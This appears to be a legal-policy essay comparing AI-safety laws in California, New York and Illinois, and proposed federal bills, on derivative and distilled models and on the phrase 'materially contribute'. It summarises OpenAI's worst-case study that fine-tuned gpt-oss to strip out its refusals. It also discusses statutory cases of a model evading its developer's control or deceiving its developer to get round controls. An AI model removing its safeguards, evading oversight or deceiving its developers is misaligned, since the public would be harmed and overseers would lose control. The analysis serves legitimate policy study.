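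If the criminal has no manual and only trains the model to stop refusing, everything dangerous in the altered copy comes from the original. The developer might have called the original safe at release, but it was safe only as long as nobody removed the refusals. The spring version of the bill would have treated it as hazardous, because that version counted capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. The final text reached much the same result through its testing duties, but it left the developer to judge how likely such a change was and what reasonable care required.

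### The open-source objection

Developers who publish a model's parameters can't control what others do with it, and opponents of SB 1047 argued that the bill would punish developers for what others did. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted by the committee, objected that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for downstream uses they couldn't control, which would make it harder to release models openly. It argued that liability should rest with "the user who intended to do harm".

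The committee addressed the objection about shutdowns with amendments that limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled and let the developer build the shutdown capability into its hardware instead of the model. The committee wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because the models it downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch". Calvin addressed the concern about people who modify models, pointing out that fine-tuning runs below the $10 million minimum would never create obligations.

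Neither reply helps a company that publishes its model's parameters. Under SB 1047, that company would still have had to take reasonable care that derivatives, including ones it would never see, did not cause or materially enable a critical harm. It could not watch for misuse, block an account or withdraw the model, as a company that keeps its model on its own servers can, so it would have had to take all its precautions before release. The bill would therefore have made it harder to release a dangerous model openly than to sell access to it.

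That difference is defensible because it reflects a difference in risk. The bill prohibited only unreasonable risks, and most open models would have posed no unreasonable risk of mass casualties even after somebody had removed their refusals. The Chamber's proposal to place liability on the user would also have excused a developer who published a model knowing that it could guide a novice through making a weapon. Ordinary tort law doesn't go that far. The objection is strongest in intermediate cases, where a developer can't tell how much danger skilled fine-tuning might add. A cautious company might then keep a useful model private even though nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

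### What replaced derivatives in SB 53

SB 53 has no separate category for derivative models. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any "subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good outputs). If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later uses 4 × 10^25 more for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model.

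The cumulative rule also covers cheaply fine-tuned copies. If a hobbyist fine-tunes a frontier model for $5,000, the copy has still had more than 10^26 operations of training, so SB 1047's gap doesn't recur. The hobbyist isn't regulated as a "frontier developer", though, because that term covers only those who have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold.

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes an open-weight release. A catastrophic risk is one in which the developer's deployment would materially contribute to an incident involving "a frontier model", and the text doesn't require that model to be the copy the developer released. On this reading, the original developer remains responsible for assessing what a modified copy could do.

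The cumulative rule may have left a different gap. Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and company B adds 4 × 10^25 operations. The result is a frontier model, but neither company has used more than 10^26 operations, so it appears to have no frontier developer. This reading seems more natural than one in which B inherits A's total. The threshold counts the original training run, so it could be read that way, but then the hobbyist would inherit the total too, and the legislature declared that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

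The two California texts also treat a developer's later versions differently. Under SB 1047, a developer that had filed its compliance statement for a covered model did not have to file another when it released a derivative. SB 53 requires a new transparency report before a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. SB 53 sets no threshold for what counts as substantial, but a large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides.

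Incident reporting only partly covers altered copies. SB 53 requires a developer to report "unauthorized" modification of a model's parameters that results in death or injury, but fine-tuning is hardly unauthorised when the developer has published the parameters under a licence that permits modification. The developer would still have to report harm from a catastrophic risk that materialised, but that requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

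### New York's clause on distilled models

A developer can also pass on a model's abilities without copying its parameters. In distillation, a large model answers many questions, and the developer trains a smaller model to give the same answers. Training the smaller model may take only a fraction of the computing power used to train the large one. SB 1047's definitions would generally not have covered the smaller model unless its own training crossed the threshold for a covered model.

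New York's legislators tried to include such models in the RAISE Act as first passed. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) also classed a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing power for it cost more than $5 million. The act defined distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

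The definition required the teacher to be a frontier model by virtue of its own size and cost, so it did not cover a model distilled from a distilled model. It also required the student to be smaller than the teacher. It was unclear whether a small model that matched its teacher only in biology, where similarity matters most, would have "similar or equivalent capabilities". A court might have decided that it did not.

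Under the clause, a distilled model counted as a frontier model, but duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such models. A start-up that spent $6 million on distillation would have made a frontier model without acquiring any duties. The clause mattered more to the developer of the original model, whose protocol had to include tests of whether people could modify the model, combine it with other software or use it "to create another frontier model" in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. That developer would therefore have had to consider whether others could copy its model's dangerous abilities cheaply by distillation.

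The act also allowed responsibility to pass by sale. If a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the buyer became the large developer. An open-weight release would not normally have had this effect, because the developer lets others use the model but keeps its own rights.

The distillation clause never took effect. Soon after the governor signed the act, the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) assumed that the clause would survive the planned amendment and advised companies with more than $500 million in revenue to check whether they had distilled a frontier model. But the amendment in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the whole article and adopted California's definitions, which don't mention distillation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final law matches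 California's on which models it covers.

Under the new wording, a distilled model would be a frontier model only if its training counted as a "material modification" of the original model, which is a strained way to describe training a separate, smaller model. If a developer distils its frontier model into a small one and an attacker uses the small one to make a weapon, the incident may involve no frontier model. The attack would then fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, however much the small model helped.

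### Testing the worst case

A developer that must account for fine-tuning by strangers can try the fine-tuning itself. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, tested them, and kept them private.

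They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, and several million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it on specialist material while it used a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions, in which contestants break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

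The researchers compared the results with those of three open-weight models from other companies and a version of o3 from which OpenAI had removed the refusals. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of the "High" level in its safety framework. For biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, towards creating a known biological threat.

| Compared with | How the fine-tuned gpt-oss did |
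|---|---|
| o3, on four biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others |
| Rival open-weight models, on the same tests | Clearly better on one test, level or slightly better on the others |
| Human experts | Better on a written test, worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols |
| o3 and DeepSeek R1, on four biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About level with o3, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
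| o3, on cybersecurity | Worse |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High level in either field. OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

The written test in the table shows why a developer can't rely on testing only the version it plans to release. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it did better than the experts. The fine-tuned model was still worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had built training material specifically for that skill. Fine-tuning removed the refusals almost completely but didn't supply all the practical skill the model lacked, which fits the distinction between unlocking an ability and creating one.

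The study has several weaknesses as evidence of what an attacker could do. The judgement that gpt-oss was below the High level depends heavily on the earlier judgement that o3 was also below it, so any mistake about o3 would carry over. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, and they acknowledge that this understates what those models could do in the worst case. The comparison therefore probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. To avoid helping attackers, they published only an outline of their training method, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the results. SB 1047's record-keeping duty wouldn't have solved this, because it didn't require developers to publish their test records.

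If gpt-oss had been a covered model, the study would have been a good response to SB 1047's requirement to assess post-training modifications. It also shows how badly the bill's $10 million minimum for derivatives fitted the danger. The study's example of an attacker's budget was seven figures, which is below that minimum, so the copy that OpenAI considered the worst realistic case would not have been a derivative under a literal reading of the bill.

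OpenAI gave weight to the finding that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. This finding might have helped a developer claim SB 1047's exclusion for public information if the rival models were too small to be covered models, but it would not help under SB 53's exclusion.

Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. The SecureBio tests omitted two of the three rival models because they came out after the analysis was complete. SB 1047 would have required a developer to re-evaluate its model's capabilities every year. After a bad result, the developer could have added safeguards to a model on its own servers or shut it down, but with an open-weight model it could have done little more than warn people who already had copies.

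## "Materially contribute" in the California, New York and Illinois laws

SB 1047 defined a disaster and then prohibited models that were too likely to bring it about. SB 53 builds the likelihood into the definition. In its text, as AGORA reproduces it, a "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" of the following:

- What a frontier developer does with a frontier model (its "development, storage, use, or deployment") will "materially contribute" to a harm.
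- The harm kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or costs more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, a frontier model does at least one of three things. It gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It carries out a cyberattack, or the equivalent of murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

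California's definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from software combined with a model if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. New York and Illinois copied these exclusions word for word.

### A foreseeable and material risk

"Foreseeable" describes the risk, so a developer can apply the word before anything has happened. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required an attacker's conduct to be foreseeable as a "probable" consequence of the developer's activities. On a strict reading, that would have excluded almost every weapons attack. Under SB 53, a very unlikely attack can still be foreseeable if a sensible person would recognise the chance of it. If tests show that a model can guide a novice through most of a weapons project, the developer can foresee the risk even if it doubts any customer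 will try.

The law doesn't specify how likely a harm must be before the risk is "material". If "material" means important enough to matter, as it probably did in "materially enabled", a developer has to weigh the probability against the size of the harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths would matter to anyone deciding whether to release a model, but a one-in-a-trillion chance would not.

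SB 1047's ban applied to "unreasonable" risks, and a risk can be reasonable because the benefits justify it. The developer of a model that speeds up vaccine research might have argued that a small added danger was acceptable. SB 53 would still cover that risk, because a justified risk can be important. SB 53 therefore covers more risks, but the consequences are milder.

### The developer's conduct

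SB 1047's definition required the model to have caused or materially enabled the harm, and addressed the developer's conduct in a separate exclusion. SB 53 puts the developer's conduct in the main clause. Summaries often miss this change. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes a risk that "the frontier model will materially contribute" to the harm, and the online guide *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* also makes the model the subject of the verb.

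For ordinary misuse, it is harmless to ask only whether the model contributed. A model has to be developed before it can contribute to a massacre, so if the model contributed, the developer's work did too. But this shortcut leaves out the words "storage" and "use". A model has the same abilities whether or not its parameters are well guarded, and whether or not the company supervises its own AI agents. Under the statute's wording, a developer has to consider how its own handling of the model adds to the danger.

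The laws require both the listed model behaviour and a material contribution by the developer. Suppose a gang gets expert advice from a model on making a nerve agent, fails to make it, and kills 60 people with guns instead. The model gave a listed kind of help, but developing it did not materially contribute to the deaths.

"Contribute" is also a weaker verb than "enable", because people often contribute to results that others would have reached without them. For example, the chemist attacked a railway station in June with the model's help, but would have attacked in October without it. It is debatable whether the model enabled a mass-casualty attack, since one would have happened anyway, but it clearly contributed to the deaths of the people on the platform in June. If he had relied on two models that each gave him full instructions, both would have contributed. Saving him $40,000 that he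 could have spent anyway probably still doesn't count, because it made no difference to anyone's death.

The closest match in tort law to "materially contribute" is California's substantial-factor test without its optional but-for sentence. No court appears to have interpreted the phrase in any of the three laws, so this is only the most likely reading.

Because the definition concerns a risk, a developer also doesn't need to determine whether an attack would have failed without the model. A court would have trouble determining this after a successful attack. If the model had raised the attacker's chance of success from 50 to 80 percent, nobody could show that he would otherwise have failed. Before release, the developer only needs to consider whether an increase of that size materially contributes to the risk.

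### The harm and the single incident

SB 53 requires more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, whereas SB 1047 referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number. Exactly 50 is not enough under SB 53, although the law firm summary *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (Greenberg Traurig, 2025) gives the threshold as "50 or more".

The financial threshold is higher than SB 1047's $500 million, and it is less clear which losses count towards it. Suppose a runaway model shuts down a power grid for a week, destroying $200 million of equipment and costing factories $3 billion in sales. The equipment is property, but the lost sales may not be. SB 53 defines property to include "intangible" property and separately excludes a fall in the value of equity (company shares). That exclusion would hardly be needed if "property" covered only physical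 things, so a court might count some other financial losses.

All of the harm must arise from a single incident. If an AI agent steals $100,000 from each of 20,000 businesses over six months, the total is $2 billion, but a developer could argue that these are 20,000 incidents. A prosecutor would reply that one agent running one fraud is one incident. The text does little to settle which reading is correct.

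### Expert help, autonomous conduct and loss of control

For weapons, the definition is written for cases where a model helps a human culprit, and it sets a minimum level of help, whereas SB 1047 would have counted any material help with a weapon. "Expert-level assistance" describes the quality of the help and "materially contribute" the difference it made, and the definition requires both. If a model gives a weapons scientist an expert explanation of something he already knows, it contributes nothing. If it saves a novice's project by teaching him basic laboratory hygiene, it contributes a great deal, but the help is only at the level of a first-year course.

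It isn't clear what kind of expert the legislature meant. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis for a July 2025 hearing, described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to explore whether people without training could make a pandemic pathogen. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four candidate pathogens and produced detailed protocols. A protocol can look like an expert's work and still fail in the lab, so whether the chatbots gave expert-level help depends partly on whether "expert" means someone with a doctorate or an experienced technician who knows why cultures die.

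The same analysis describes researchers who altered a drug-design system in 2022 to seek toxicity, and got 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in six hours. Such a specialised system would almost certainly not be a foundation model under SB 53, so the law would not cover it even if its output were expert-level. This supports Newsom's complaint about small specialised models.

By contrast, the cyberattack and crime provisions apply only if no human is meaningfully involved. A hacker who approves every command has meaningfully supervised the agent, but someone who tells it to break into a bank and leaves it running overnight probably has not. It is harder to say whether a hacker who picks the target and reads a summary every hour has done so. SB 1047 would have covered all three cases if the attack was on critical infrastructure and the damage was large enough.

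This part of the definition covers conduct that would be a listed crime, such as murder, if a human had committed it. Murder requires a guilty state of mind. If a model running a chemical plant kills 60 people through a bad decision, a human who did the same might be guilty only of negligence, and the deaths would then fall outside this part of the definition.

They might come under loss of control if the model had ignored an instruction to stop. That part requires neither a crime nor a human user. It applies even if the model evades only its user's control, so an agent that ignores the customer using it could qualify even if the developer could still switch it off. In such a case, the developer would have no criminal to blame. It could still blame a careless customer who gave the agent too much access, but two parties can both contribute materially to the same harm.

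### From the July 2025 draft to the signed law

SB 53 began in 2025 as a whistleblower bill. AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* says the first version protected employees who reported "critical risks", meaning foreseeable risks of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. By July the bill had safety and reporting duties, the term "catastrophic risk", and the phrase "materially contribute", whose subject was the developer's conduct. That phrase stayed the same in later versions, but much of the text around it changed.

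| Part of the definition | July 2025 draft | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Models | A large developer's foundation models, whatever the size of the particular model | Frontier models only |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm over $1 billion | Damage to "rights in money or property" | "damage to, or loss of, property", excluding the value of equity |
| Event | "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "single incident" |
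| Weapons | "expert-level assistance" | The same |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting or assisting in one | Conducting one without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, and any serious or violent felony, with "limited human intervention" | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, with "no meaningful" human involvement |
| Loss of control | Evading the developer or user | The same |

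Most of the changes narrowed the definition. Under the July text, the agent that defrauded 20,000 businesses would have been engaged in a single scheme, and a model that helped a human hacker would have counted. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the narrower definitions among the concessions to opponents. The reduction from 100 victims to 50, however, broadened the definition.

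### New York and Illinois

The California text reached New York through Governor Kathy Hochul. According to City & State New York (2025), she opened negotiations over RAISE with a proposal nearly identical to SB 53. MultiState reports that she had threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused the proposal. The compromise kept several of New York's provisions but none of its original causal wording.

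The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May 2026 after adopting four floor amendments, and the General Assembly completed passage on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, still used "critical harm" and "caused or materially enabled", so legislators had both approaches before them.

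The California, New York and Illinois laws define catastrophic risk in the same words, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The differences are in neighbouring provisions of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and of the amended New York law.

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
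|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of catastrophic risk | Original text | Same wording | Same wording |
| Published safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" the listed topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" them | California's wording, from 2028 |
| Sharing a model without "deploying" it | For developing or evaluating the model | The same | Also for researching it |
| Frontier developer | Has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to train a frontier model | The same | Trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" |
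| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after a determination, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours after learning such facts |

The Illinois definition of a frontier developer might close a gap in California's, which appears not to cover a company that pushes someone else's model over the threshold. Illinois omits the phrase about what "the person has used" and counts earlier training toward its threshold, so the state could more easily argue that such a company is covered, though the omission may only be tidier drafting.

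New York's law still reflects its earlier concern with other people's crimes. Under the New York State Senate's text, nothing in the law prevents a large developer from "asserting that another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. Illinois did not copy this. The clause makes little practical difference, because New York fines developers for failures such as not publishing or not reporting, which they can't excuse by blaming an attacker. A defendant in an ordinary tort case could already make the argument without the clause.

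### When a developer must report an incident

All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define that term with different verbs than they use to define catastrophic risk.

| Event | Causal wording | Harm required | July 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to the parameters, alters them or steals them | "results in" | One death or bodily injury | No harm required |
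| A catastrophic risk comes true | "resulting from" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | The same structure, with more than 100 victims |
| The developer loses control of the model | "causing" | One death or bodily injury | Property damage also counted |
| The model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this | "demonstrates" | No injury, but materially increased catastrophic risk | No increase in risk required |

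"Results in" and "causing" ordinarily require a but-for cause, which is a stricter link than "materially contribute", but the amount of harm required is much smaller. A developer has to report the theft of a model if the thief uses it to injure one person and the injury would not have happened without the theft.

The combination leaves a gap. Suppose a customer uses a publicly available model to make a chemical weapon and injures 12 people. Nobody stole the model, and the developer never lost control of it. On the natural reading, no catastrophic risk has materialised because fewer than 51 people were injured, so no report is due. Yet this is probably the event a regulator would most want to hear about. A regulator could argue that a risk of mass death has partly materialised, but the definition has no wording about partial materialisation.

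The laws might also not cover a disaster that nobody could have foreseen, because a catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable. It would be hard, though, to argue that a disaster was unforeseeable after it had killed 300 people.

The causal verbs also affect timing. Suppose a thief copies a model on 1 March. On 10 April a home-made device injures a bystander. On 20 April the police tell the developer that they have found the stolen model on a suspect's computer, along with his questions about the device. On 1 June an expert confirms that the suspect could not have built the device without the model's answers.

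Under the July draft, the 15 days would have started when the developer discovered the theft. Under the signed California law, the theft alone is not an incident, so nothing is due in March. The developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 1 June, when it learned that the theft had caused the injury, and report by 16 June. In New York and Illinois, the police evidence of 20 April would probably support a reasonable belief, so the report would be due by 23 April. New York's wording leaves a developer some room to claim that the reporting period starts with its own later "determination", an option that Illinois removed.

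Each law also sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone doesn't meet the definition of an incident, however dangerous the thief, so this deadline doesn't apply to it either. Reporting duties elsewhere in the law may cover such a theft.

Illinois's reporting section has no start date of its own, so it presumably applies from the date the act takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine gives that date as 1 January 2027, a year before the framework and audit duties begin.

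### What follows from a catastrophic risk

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not prohibit a developer from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The July draft of SB 53 made this explicit. If a deployment "would pose a catastrophic risk", the developer had to explain its reasoning but could then lawfully go ahead. The signed law dropped that rule and requires only summaries of the developer's risk assessments and their results.

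Frontier developers now have several duties concerning catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it tests for and reduces the risk, and must summarise its assessments in a public report when it releases a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risk from using its models internally. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about the risk.

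The law can still restrict a release indirectly, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If the developer commits in its framework not to release a model that gives expert-level help with weapons, releasing one breaks the law. The developer chooses these commitments, however, and can change them by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. A cautious company therefore takes on more legal risk than a company that promises little.

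New York and Illinois set one direct condition on release. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the administrative costs. The statement covers the company's owners and contact details, not risk. In Illinois, the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, according to the Illinois General Assembly's text.

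The definition also affects which employees the law protects when they raise concerns. Under the July draft, an employee could report that the company's activities "pose a catastrophic risk". The signed version requires reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from such a risk, or that the developer has broken the law. It also protects only employees who work on critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* attributes these limits to bargaining with industry in the final weeks.

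### Whether the laws should define "materially contribute"

The phrase "materially contribute" appears twice in the definition of catastrophic risk, but none of the three laws defines it. California's codified section defines 12 other terms, including "affiliate" and "model weight", according to Counsel Stack's copy. New York's law defines 16 and Illinois's defines 15.

Even specialists paraphrase "materially contribute" loosely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes a risk that a model's development or use "will result in" the harm, and the committee's September synopsis used "would result in". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* uses "materially contribute" for deaths but "result in" for property damage, although the statute uses the same verb for both. "Result in" sounds like a but-for test, so a company that relied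 on one of these summaries might leave out a risk that its model would speed up attacks or make them somewhat more likely to succeed.

There are good reasons to leave the phrase open. Any precise threshold, such as a 20 percent increase in an attacker's chance of success, would be arbitrary, and nobody could measure it for most attacks. The laws instead require large developers to define and publish their own capability thresholds, so outsiders can compare companies' interpretations. Misreading the phrase also has minor consequences. A developer that reads it too broadly writes a few extra pages, whereas under SB 1047 it might have shelved a useful model. Few companies had to interpret the phrase at first. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) counted two publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI qualified as large.

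The main objection is that developers interpret the phrase themselves and have an interest in reading it narrowly. A developer could decide that a model contributes materially only if an attack would be impossible without it, and then report that its model poses no catastrophic risk. The ban on false statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, and a narrow reading is easier to defend as reasonable when the phrase is undefined. The frameworks have to describe the thresholds but not the legal interpretation behind them, so readers may not notice that a developer has used a narrow reading.

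Employees, by contrast, have to guess whether a risk qualifies before they speak. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the standard "difficult to prove, arbitrary and ambiguous", and questions whether it covers human error or design flaws. The article overstates the burden, since an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. But an employee whose job is at stake will want more certainty than "materially contribute" provides.

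Courts may not settle the meaning of "materially contribute" soon. Under the New York and Illinois laws, only the attorney general can sue for the main fines, and victims get no new right to sue. Most cases would be about a missing document or a late report, which a court could often decide without interpreting the phrase.

Regulators are more likely to clarify the phrase. New York's act has a section on rulemaking, and the responsible agencies in New York and Illinois must publish annual reports with any changes they recommend to the law, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. In California's narrower annual review, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

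On balance, the legislatures were right not to set a number, but they could have required each developer to publish what it takes "materially contribute" to mean. A paragraph from each company would have been enough. Regulators could then have corrected these definitions before an attack, when a company still has no particular victim or lawsuit in mind.

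## Bills that use the definition to limit liability or government power

Under the state laws, developers benefit from a narrow reading of "materially contribute" because they must assess and disclose every risk the phrase covers. In 2026, legislators and companies also used such definitions to decide when victims may not sue a developer and when the government may stop a model. If the causal link is loose, a liability shield protects the developer from lawsuits over more harms, and a power to suspend models lets the government intervene more often.

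### The liability shield in Illinois SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Illinois SB 3444 on 4 February 2026. The bill defines critical harm much as New York's RAISE Act did when it first passed, with the same thresholds (100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage) and the same restriction to weapons and autonomous crimes. But it requires the harm to be "caused or materially enabled by a frontier model", rather than by the developer's conduct.

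New York had used its definition to ban dangerous releases. In SB 3444, the definition set out the harms for which a developer "shall not be held liable", provided that the developer:

- did not "intentionally or recklessly" cause the harm;
- had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
- published a transparency report at release, summarising its risk assessments and what it had done about the risks.

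The publishing conditions did not apply if the developer reasonably foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify for the protection by agreeing to be bound by certain European Union requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. Complying with another state's similar law was also enough, so a company that obeyed SB 53 could probably have claimed the protection without doing anything more.

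A developer is reckless if it knows about a serious risk and disregards it. The bill would therefore have ended liability for ordinary carelessness, which most lawsuits against a developer would allege. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that intent or recklessness is not a common standard for highly dangerous activities, for which liability typically does not depend on fault.

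The shield and its exception also use different verbs. The shield covers harms that a model "caused or materially enabled", but a developer loses it only by recklessly causing them. Suppose a company releases a model that it knows will guide people through making nerve agents, and a customer uses it to carry out an attack. A court could hold that the company recklessly caused the attack, because tort law sometimes treats a careless party as a legal cause of someone else's foreseeable crime. But the company would argue that enabling the attack isn't enough, because the legislature mentioned enabling in the shield and not in the exception.

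The victims would have had trouble arguing that the attack was not a critical harm, because to win a negligence suit they would have had to prove that the company's careless release of the model caused their injuries. That proof would normally also show that the model had "caused or materially enabled" the harm, which is a condition of the company's protection. If the shield had covered only harms that models inflict by themselves, it would not have blocked lawsuits over attacks by people who used a model.

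SB 3444 also lacks RAISE's rule on intervening human actors and California's exclusion for public information. Both limits help developers when the definition imposes a duty, but in a liability shield, either would have removed protection for some harms and left the developer to defend itself under ordinary tort law.

Under SB 3444, a developer would also benefit from a higher injury count, because it could be sued if its carelessness led to 99 serious injuries but not if it led to 100. Suppose an attacker seriously injures 130 people with a model's help and could have injured 80 of them alone. If a bill used the definition to impose a duty, the developer would argue that the model accounted for only 50 of the injuries. Under SB 3444, it would argue that the model had enabled all 130.

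### What Illinois would have received in return

OpenAI supported the bill, telling Wired in a statement that Munis quotes that the approach reduces "the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems" while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's state government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the bill's protection, since developers would still have been liable for reckless conduct and for any harm too small to be critical. But Anthropic had told California in 2024 that developers should be partly liable for catastrophes their poor safety protocols contributed to, and SB 3444 would have excused most such cases.

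Illinois would have received little in return for the protection, because California already required large developers to publish similar documents, and a legislature can reasonably offer protection in exchange for precautions that companies would not otherwise take. The protocol had to contain only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, thresholds and safeguards, and nothing required the safeguards to be adequate. The developer also had to follow the protocol only "prior to the release", so a company that promised to monitor its users and then stopped after release would apparently have kept its protection. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

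Anthropic backed a different bill, SB 3261, which, according to Munis, would have required public safety plans and made developers liable if their models caused certain kinds of harm to children. Neither company's bill became the Illinois law. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the committee deadline for SB 3444 three times and sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, a day after passing SB 315. The action list shows no committee vote.

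### Anthropic's draft for suspending models

Anthropic proposed using the definition to limit the government's power. In October 2026, Politico reported that the company had been pitching members of Congress a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

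Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that the proposal mirrors language in SB 53. Both accounts paraphrase the causal link. If the draft kept the verb "materially contribute", as seems likely, a judge could suspend a model without finding that an attack would fail without the model. That would help the government, but the other conditions would still limit its power.

"Imminent" is probably the hardest condition to meet. A test can show that a model would help a novice grow a pathogen, but it can't show when a novice will try, and the work might take a year. The list of dangers is also shorter than the one in SB 53, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* names a fourth danger, the automation of AI research, which it says could amplify the other three. That danger would fit badly into a definition that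 requires a particular kind of attack.

According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, reporters pointed out that the thresholds are high and that the draft comes from a company it would regulate. Anthropic replied that the draft follows its earlier policy framework and called the policies "sensible". A spokesperson told Reuters that the draft would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments". *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, November 2026), a law firm's summary, notes that none of the incidents disclosed by the leading companies has caused harm on this scale. But a judge would be assessing a risk, and an AI agent's harmless escape could still be evidence that a much worse one was coming.

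Anthropic had a recent reason to want limits on who can stop a model. CNA reports that the US government forced the company in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The News International attributes the suspension to export controls, which the government lifted on 30 June. According to press reports, the draft would prevent any agency from forcing such a suspension again, whatever its reason.

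### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. It defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as SB 53 does, including the phrase "materially contribute", the thresholds and the three exclusions. The main change is in the weapons clause, which replaces SB 53's "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons to the list. A model that helps a human hacker build a destructive program could therefore count under the federal bill, though it would not under the state laws.

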